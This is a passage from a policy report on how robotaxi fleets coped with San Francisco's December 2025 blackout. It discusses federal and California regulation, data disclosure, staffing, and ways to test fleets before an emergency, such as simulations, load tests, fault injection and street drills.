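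The rule could use measurements the operator already takes. It might stop new trips if cars wait more than two minutes for an assistant, if a depot loses power, or if more cars need retrieval than the crews can reach in half an hour. The city could add its own trigger, such as the opening of its emergency operations centre. In December, the depot trigger would have stopped new trips at about 3 p.m., nearly three hours before Waymo did.

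If an operator suspends hundreds of cars at once, they all need parking at the same time. The operator should therefore begin by refusing new trips and parking the empty cars, one district at a time, while traffic is still moving. The duty manager should have the authority to order this without an executive's approval. The manager should also be able to reverse the order quickly, because a false alarm loses some fares and leaves some people without a ride.

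### Federal action and the utilities commission

On 8 July 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers of driverless cars in a letter that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" in the cars, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). The agency set no standard and named no company in the letter, but it summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement. On 30 July it opened a public consultation on new guidance that will cover dealings with emergency responders. As part of the same package, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

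Representative Kevin Mullin's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make much of this compulsory. It would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, starting 90 days after the bill became law. Officials could keep cars out of an area for up to 72 hours and renew the order. If a driverless car failed to comply within two minutes, its company could operate it only to drive it out, which is closer to the ban that the DMV dropped. Companies would also have to write guides showing responders how to move, disable and tow each vehicle, and give them to local emergency agencies and the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent. The department would publish the guides online. It would have two years to set minimum standards for all these requirements, enforced by civil penalties.

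Fischer thought Congress might attach such provisions to the renewal of the main surface-transport law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, had a different priority for the renewal and asked Congress for a voluntary federal pilot programme that could override state laws, to avoid a patchwork of them. Depending on its wording, such a programme could displace some of California's rules before SB 1246 takes effect.

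California's utilities commission opened a rulemaking on driverless passenger services in August 2025. In its January filing, Waymo argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address, because the company had already made improvements. In February, while the parties were still arguing about what the proceeding should cover, San Francisco asked the commission to take up disaster planning early. It also asked the commission to work with the DMV on requiring companies to draw up emergency plans with local agencies and test them in joint exercises. The commission's staff later requested and obtained Waymo's passenger-safety procedures for disruptions, but this did not create a new rule for all companies.

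### What cities and companies still dispute

Waymo released its December totals but maintained its claim that stoppage data are confidential. San Francisco wants the number, duration and location of stops to be public because the stops happen on public roads and affect emergency planning. Ride-hailing companies have fought over similar claims for more than a decade. The city fears a repeat, so it wants the commission to list in advance which data are public.

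The DMV now requires reports of each "vehicle immobilization", according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The term covers a stop in an active lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the car or a human drives it, on site or remotely. At most 63 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout would count, because the other cars eventually drove on by themselves. The reports include how long each car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. From 2028, SB 1246 will also require the DMV to publish quarterly summaries for each company.

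Summaries will let the public compare companies, but a fire chief can't use them to find out which streets keep getting blocked. Companies could reasonably give emergency planners the exact locations in confidence and publish only the number of blockages and how long they lasted. This would address most of the privacy objection, and rivals would learn little from the published figures.

San Francisco argues that a company's duties should grow with its fleet because the risk to the whole city grows too. One version of SB 1246 required a remote assistant for every three cars, and a later version required one for every five. Waymo had more than 2,100 cars around San Francisco and Los Angeles by September. At one assistant for every five cars, it would have needed more than 420 assistants for them, six times as many as it had on duty worldwide in February. Reason Foundation objected that a fixed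 ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help.

The Assembly committee recommended removing the ratio, and the final law has none. The committee had cited research by Bogg and Birrell that found people supervised automated vehicles best with five to seven each. But those people watched the vehicles continuously, which Waymo's assistants don't do. In the earlier blackout example, 75 assistants were enough for 800 cars, or about one for every 11. The number needed depended on how often the cars requested help, so Reason Foundation is right that a fixed ratio is a poor measure. San Francisco is also right, because doubling the fleet would double the number of assistants needed in such a blackout.

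SB 1246 requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions their own planning identifies. It also requires enough staff to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider telecommunications failure has cut the cars off. The staffing duty is strict, and the December backlog would probably have breached it. The capacity duty depends on how good the company's forecast is, so regulators should check that the forecast includes a blackout.

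Cities also object to paying for the work. Conklin argues that taxpayers should not bear the cost of moving stalled robotaxis. The industry association responds more generally that its members have put significant resources into training responders and talk to them daily. California's laws require companies to provide the hotline for free and let the state charge them for certifying their training, but don't require companies to pay for responders' time.

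Charging fleet operators by the hour would recover little. At $100 an hour, Waymo would have owed $260 for the time San Francisco's dispatchers spent calling it in December. The main harm was that those dispatchers were unavailable to other people, which a payment wouldn't undo. A charge for each car that responders have to move would make more sense if it were high enough that operators would save money by hiring another retrieval crew.

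The industry's broadest objection is that the rules overlap and prescribe too much. Its association asked legislators to let AB 1777 and the DMV's regulations take effect before adding to them. The Assembly committee partly agreed, finding that the June version of SB 1246 duplicated existing reporting and might conflict with federal law. Legislators then dropped the ratio, a five-minute limit on obstructions by drivable cars and several smaller fines.

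Some of the remaining duties fill real gaps, since the earlier rules did not require a technician at the scene or a warning to the city about a fleetwide failure. San Francisco reports that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, which is a reason not to rely on goodwill. Delaying the new duties until July 2028 allows two years to see whether the earlier rules work, but Waymo plans to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027.

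## Testing a fleet before the emergency

An operator may promise to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and clear a blocked street within 30 minutes, but it can't know whether it could do either with hundreds of cars stuck until it has tried. Waiting for real emergencies to find out is slow and harmful. Operators can instead run tests, which range from replaying old records on a computer to putting cars in the way of a real fire engine.

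### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet fails in a fraction p of citywide emergencies, and each emergency is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. When n is large, the highest p that they can't rule out is about

p = 3/n

They call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

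A car that has crossed 3,000 dark junctions without trouble may therefore still fail at one in 1,000. Emergencies are much rarer, and the shortcut is too rough for small numbers. By the exact formula, a fleet that has handled five emergencies without failing could still fail in up to 45% of them. It would need to handle 59 without failing to bring that limit below 5%, which would take about 30 years in a city with two emergencies a year.

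ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise without any part breaking, applies the same logic to distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives its formula for how far a company must drive without a hazardous event:

distance = −ln(α)/A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of such events, and α is the tolerated chance of passing a car that exceeds it. With α at 5%, the distance is 3/A. The California DMV requires at least 50,000 miles of driving in each phase of testing for ordinary cars. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 16,700 miles. Waymo's fleet was driving 50,000 miles every two hours by February 2026. The DMV also requires a written safety case, so it doesn't rely on mileage alone.

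The formula works only if the driving covers the relevant hazards, and a million miles under working traffic lights are not evidence of how cars will behave in a blackout. The usual models also assume that the failure rate stays constant and that events are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. In the December 2025 blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which provided thousands of trials of one car at one junction but only a single trial of the whole fleet.

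Confidence is hard to rebuild after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who has reached 95% confidence in a vehicle's classification software and then sees it fail once. The amount of failure-free operation needed to restore that confidence depends on the assessor's starting assumptions, and in one extreme case no amount is enough. A regulator who trusted a fleet because it had never had a mass stoppage is in a similar position after the first one. The regulator also can't wait years for another blackout to see whether the repairs worked.

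### What a test of one car misses

In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the safety specialist Koopman used a 98% success rate as an example. If 98% of cars handle a dark traffic light correctly, 20 cars in 1,000 don't. If the 800 cars in a fleet each cross ten dark junctions on the way home, with a 98% chance of success at each, nearly 150 will get stuck at least once.

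Disruption also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019) simulated traffic in which hackers had disabled some of the cars. Traffic stopped abruptly once the disabled cars formed a connected barrier across the road, an effect physicists call percolation. As a rough illustration, suppose a two-lane street is 100 car lengths long. If stopped cars fill 2% of the spaces at random, the chance that two stand side by side somewhere, blocking both lanes, is about 4%. At 10%, the chance is about 63%.

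The jam then spreads. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) modelled a grid of 200-metre streets and blocked some of them. Queues backed up into the neighbouring streets and blocked those too, until the whole grid jammed. Both models describe a worse case than San Francisco's, because most of Waymo's stopped cars eventually drove on. Still, a test with ten cars could go perfectly without showing what would happen with 100.

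### Replaying past emergencies

The cheapest test is to run the current software on the record of a past emergency. An operator can replay the sensor logs from a junction where the traffic lights were out and see whether the software would still have requested help. It can also run the help requests from that emergency through its new alarm. In December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and a replay would show how much earlier the alarm would have gone off. Running the alarm on a year of ordinary days would show how often it goes off when nothing is wrong.

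The drivers in a recording can't react to the new car. If the old car waited and the new one moves off, they carry on as though it were still standing there, so the replay is reliable only until the new car behaves differently from the old one. A recording is also limited to what happened that day. The December blackout fell on a Saturday, and the city advised residents to stay at home, according to Waymo. A blackout on a weekday evening would probably have put far more traffic on the same streets.

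Cities can't run this test themselves because the companies hold the logs. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) wants a joint review of Waymo's stops, partly because planners often base disaster exercises on what went wrong last time.

### Simulating scenes that cars rarely meet

Simulation can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Waymo (2026) has built the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera images and matching lidar (laser distance) readings. Its published examples include a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. An operator can vary such scenes as often as it likes and test its driving software on each version.

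Waymo published the simulated flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, and in April one of its cars drove into deep water in Texas. The company may not have tested that car's software on such scenes. Even so, simulating a flood convincingly is much easier than making sure every car avoids a real one.

A simulator may also share the driving model's errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driver, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving all run on the same underlying AI. This lets the company improve all three together. But if that AI has wrongly learned that deep water always has waves, the simulator will draw waves on every deep flood, the driver will pass the test by looking for waves, and the critic will not detect the error.

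To reduce this risk, a separate team could build some of the scenes from physical measurements. Sameer Kher of the engineering-software company Synopsys told Yoshida that a virtual model should rest on physical principles its makers can explain. The operator should also repeat a sample of the scenes on a test track with real water, real smoke and unlit signals.

### Simulating the whole fleet

A whole-fleet simulation puts hundreds of cars on a map of the city and has them share one queue for remote assistance, one phone network and a limited number of parking spaces. In most tests of driving software, no car has to wait because another has used up a shared resource. Each simulated car can be simple, with rules for when it requests help, how long it waits and how much of the road it blocks. A computer can then simulate the same evening hundreds of times with the cars starting in different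 positions.

A simulation is an inexpensive way to find the number of cars at which the queue gets out of control, or to compare hiring more assistants with recalling cars earlier. Its results depend on estimated rates, so the operator should first try to reproduce a real emergency. Given the times at which the lights failed in December and the 829 cars that entered the area, a good simulation should produce roughly 1,593 stops, with serious delays beginning around 5 p.m. If it can't, the operator shouldn't put much trust in its forecast for an earthquake. A match is encouraging but doesn't prove the model right, because a modeller with enough adjustable rates can match almost any single evening.

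### Load tests on the remote staff

A load test sends real assistants more requests than they normally get. The operator can make the extra requests from recordings, while a separate team looks after the cars on the road. The load should rise in steps until waiting times grow sharply, because a test that stops at the expected load doesn't show how much capacity is left.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested several ways for people to guide automated vehicles through roadworks remotely. Its data suggest that one operator can handle several requests in parallel, within limits. According to the paper, those limits depend mostly on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. But the operators it tested were alert and refreshed. A blackout may begin in the seventh hour of a shift, so a useful load test should include tired people and last several hours.

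The company should load-test the hotline too. Some test callers should hang up after a minute, as an overworked dispatcher might, so that the company has to find out what they wanted.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Netflix made it famous in about 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down Netflix's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the results. Netflix later practised for the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region by moving that region's traffic to another. In September 2015 a database fault disrupted Amazon's Northern Virginia region for hours, and Netflix credited those exercises with keeping its own interruption brief.

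Google has held company-wide disaster tests since 2006, and Kripa Krishnan, who managed them, described some of the results in 2012. In one test, a data centre had to run on generators and buy diesel while headquarters was out of reach. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. The first time Google tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it, but the line had room for only 40. A software simulation probably wouldn't include either problem.

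Drills can also leave out the failure that eventually happens. In October 2021 Facebook's services went down for about six hours because its data centres had lost the network connecting them. Facebook had never practised losing that network, though its drills for losing a whole region helped it restore services without a new overload. The outage began with a command meant to check the network's capacity, so even a routine check can do serious damage.

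A robotaxi operator has to test more carefully than Netflix because a stalled car can block an ambulance. It could start by cutting the connection to five parked cars, then to 20 empty ones on quiet streets at night, and end the test if any car blocks a lane for more than two minutes. It could also switch dispatch to a backup cloud region in the small hours. To put a realistic load on remote staff, it could have cars send confirmation requests at ordinary junctions and drive on without waiting for the answers. Testing the fleet with the traffic lights off would require the city's help, since only the city can switch them off.

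### What the electricity industry learns from GridEx

In a tabletop exercise, managers and officials talk through an invented emergency while an organiser adds complications. The exercise may cost less than a good simulation, but it requires busy people from several organisations to be in the same room. It works well for finding gaps in authority, such as two agencies that each expect the other to close a road. It can't measure how long anything takes, because participants only describe what they would do.

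The North American electricity industry goes further with GridEx, an exercise it holds every two years. More than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII in November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023, according to Graham's *GridEx VIII*. Executives hold a tabletop discussion, while operating staff respond to a shared scenario over two days. In the exercise, Great River Energy, a power cooperative in Minnesota, had to deal with a substation fire, a cybersecurity breach, a wildfire, a winter storm and a widespread power cut.

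GridEx has exposed legal problems as well as technical ones. In one GridEx VIII scenario, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear plant. Utility Dive reported that participants found government agencies gave varying guidance about which defences were legal, and that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground. A robotaxi exercise might raise similar legal questions, such as whether a bus driver may push a stalled car out of the way.

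An earlier round, GridEx VI in 2021, found that a complex attack would leave communications "severely strained" and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday. The US energy department's emergency office, CESER, later used lessons from GridEx to design a much smaller drill, described in its *Connected Under Pressure*. In the drill, organisations try to reach one another over their backup systems and review the order in which they would use their primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels. Robotaxi operators could run a simple version of this, for example by having the duty manager try once a month to reach the city's emergency centre without using the public phone network.

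GridEx also offers a short version with ready-made events for utilities that can't spare many staff. A similar kit would suit small robotaxi companies and towns with only a few emergency planners. NERC published its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, along with planned improvements for the 2027 exercise, according to the American Public Power Association. Robotaxi operators have no equivalent shared report.

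### Drills on the street

Koopman has proposed "a full-dress rehearsal in San Francisco", modelled on airport drills. The Federal Aviation Administration requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. In the drills where Koopman played a casualty, real ambulances drove out to the runway. A drill like this can reveal that the emergency contact list has a wrong phone number or leaves out a hospital. A simulation would probably miss both errors, because its makers would work from the same list.

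Rob Rhoads, a retired firefighter who helped plan drills for the Department of Homeland Security, told Yoshida that organisers should decide whether they want to teach skills, identify weaknesses or put on a show. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026) complicates that choice for robotaxis by proposing to require companies to join emergency simulations that serve as an audit of their fleets and plans. The simulations would check whether the cars still function when roads become one-way, officers direct traffic at hundreds of junctions, debris covers the street and communications fail.

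An audit attaches consequences to the exercise, but a company that could lose its permit over a bad result will want an easy scenario. Regulators could therefore choose the audit scenario themselves and let companies hold practice drills beforehand without penalties for failures.

There appears to be no published account of a full-scale drill with a robotaxi fleet in 2026. San Francisco wants the state to require joint exercises, including tabletop exercises and, where a city requests them, exercises on the road. At the March hearing, supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to help draw up joint emergency protocols and plans with money from a federal road-safety grant, according to SFCTA. A drill could then test those plans.

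### A test plan for 800 cars

Suppose an operator has 800 cars, 40 remote assistants on duty and four depots with room for 200 cars each. Its test emergency begins at 4:30 p.m. on a winter weekday.

| Minutes from the start | What happens | What the organisers watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Traffic lights go dark across a third of the city | When the alarm goes off, and who responds |
| 15 | Half the mobile capacity fails | Which messages the cars send first |
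| 30 | One depot loses power | Where its 200 cars go |
| 45 | Calls to emergency services reach 40% above normal | Whether dispatchers can still get through to the operator |
| 75 | A fire starts inside the dark area | How quickly robotaxis clear a route for the engines |
| 180 | Power and phone service return | Whether the restart causes a new overload |

The operator takes this scenario through a series of tests over 12 weeks.

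1. In week 1, engineers replay records from earlier power cuts and check when the alarm would have gone off.
2. In weeks 2 and 3, they run the driving software through 3,000 simulated dark junctions, some with rain, police hand signals or another robotaxi stuck in front. If all 3,000 go well, the failure rate in the simulator is probably below one in 1,000.
3. In weeks 4 and 5, they simulate the whole fleet 300 times. They then repeat the runs with only a quarter of the mobile capacity, since residents phoning home may leave the cars with much less than half.
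4. In week 6, assistants in the last three hours of an evening shift receive 1,200 requests an hour, then 2,400, then 4,000. At one minute each, 40 people can answer only 2,400, so the last step tests whether the duty manager calls in more staff and parks cars in time.
5. In weeks 7 and 8, engineers cut the links of 20 empty cars at night and switch off the mains supply at one depot. The other three have room for 600 cars, so the dispatch software has to find places for 200 more.
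6. In week 9, the operator holds a tabletop exercise with the police, the fire service, the bus agency, a phone company and the towing firms. Halfway through, the organiser announces that nobody can reach the duty manager.
7. On a Sunday in week 12, the city closes a dozen blocks around a fire station and turns off the signals. Forty robotaxis drive in among volunteers' cars, the organisers secretly disable two of them, and a fire engine has to get out.

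The operator and the city agree on the pass marks before the first test. The marks below are only examples, and a real city would have to set its own.

| Measure | Illustrative pass mark | San Francisco, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest stop in a live lane | 30 minutes | Not published |
| Time to clear a route for an emergency vehicle | 10 minutes from the request | One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
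| Hotline wait | 30 seconds on every call | One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold |
| Cars needing retrieval | 1%, or 8 of 800 | About 63 retrievals, with 829 cars in the area |
| Time from the surge in requests to stopping new trips | 10 minutes | About 55 minutes |

The marks affect one another. If eight cars need retrieval at once and none may block a lane for more than 30 minutes, the operator needs about eight crews nearby, because one crew can rarely clear two cars in that time. The mark for emergency routes is stricter, so some crews would have to wait beside the main routes from fire stations and hospitals.

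The street drill can't confirm that the fleet meets the 1% mark for retrievals. Even if none of the other 38 cars needed retrieval, the true rate could be as high as 7.6%, and that assumes the cars fail independently. The operator has to estimate the rate from simulations and real incidents, and use the drill to find mistakes nobody had thought of.

### How a pass can mislead

The average stop time can hide long blockages on individual streets. If 790 cars each stop for one minute and ten block the road outside a hospital for an hour, the average stop lasts less than two minutes. The pass marks therefore use the longest stop and every hotline call. The operator should also map the stops to see where the long ones cluster.

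If staff know the date of a test, the company may put its best assistants on the shift, charge every car and park tow trucks nearby. A street drill can't be secret because the city has to close roads, but a load test can happen on any evening within an agreed month, with only a few safety controllers told in advance. The report on each test should state how many people were on duty and how many would be on a normal evening.

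A good test result can also become outdated as the fleet grows. After the December blackout, Waymo said it was refining its early confirmation process to match its current scale, Insurance Journal reported. The staffing example shows how sudden the change can be. With 40 assistants and five requests an hour from each moving car, a fleet of 400 passes easily because it sends at most 2,000 requests an hour, which the staff can handle. With 800 cars and the same staff, about 320 cars are standing still.

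New software can also make test results out of date. Replays and simulations are cheap enough to repeat at every major release, and the operator can save the expensive tests for changes to the fallback rules, the remote-assistance system or the size of the fleet.

### Should test results limit the size of a fleet?

Koopman and Cummings, the former federal safety adviser, want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman told Reuters that after a company's bad response to a blackout, regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand proof that it could handle an earthquake. California's regulator can already limit a company's fleet for safety reasons, but it hasn't tied that power to an emergency test.

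Such a rule might let a company run up to one and a half times as many cars in a city as it had when it last passed the test. If Waymo's planned national growth from 4,000 cars to 20,000 happened in one city, the company would need about four tests on the way. A fixed timetable would work less well. Graham explains that American electricity standards require utilities to test some incident plans every 15 months and others every 36. Waymo plans to grow fivefold in roughly 15 months, so all of that growth could happen between two tests.

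The main argument for a limit is that overload begins suddenly and is hard to predict from small fleets. A limit would also give companies a commercial reason to prepare. Extra assistants and retrieval crews now mostly save other people's time, but they would help pay for themselves if a company couldn't pass a test and expand without them.

The most serious objection is that if robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, each month of delay leaves some passengers in more dangerous cars. That steady harm has to be weighed against the risk of a rare disaster. The number of cars is also a crude measure, because 400 around one hospital could do more harm than 800 spread across a region. Two companies that each pass with 800 cars may still fail together, since they share the roads and perhaps the tow trucks.

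Walker Smith and Wansley worry instead that companies will own too few cars for an evacuation. A company has little reason to buy a car that would earn money only in an emergency, especially where price-gouging laws limit the fare. They want officials to set an industry-wide minimum fleet and subsidise the extra cars. They cite the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft for government use in emergencies. A low cap on fleet size would make it harder to keep extra cars for evacuations.

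A better rule would limit the number of cars a company has in traffic during an emergency instead of the number it owns. A company that had passed the test with 800 cars could run 1,200 on an ordinary day, but it would have to park 400 of them within perhaps 20 minutes of the alarm, starting with the empty ones. Passengers would keep whatever everyday safety the larger fleet offers, and emergency managers could call the parked cars back out for an evacuation. But the company would have to show in a test that it can park 400 cars while the streets are filling up. If it can't, the regulator should limit how many it runs on ordinary days too.
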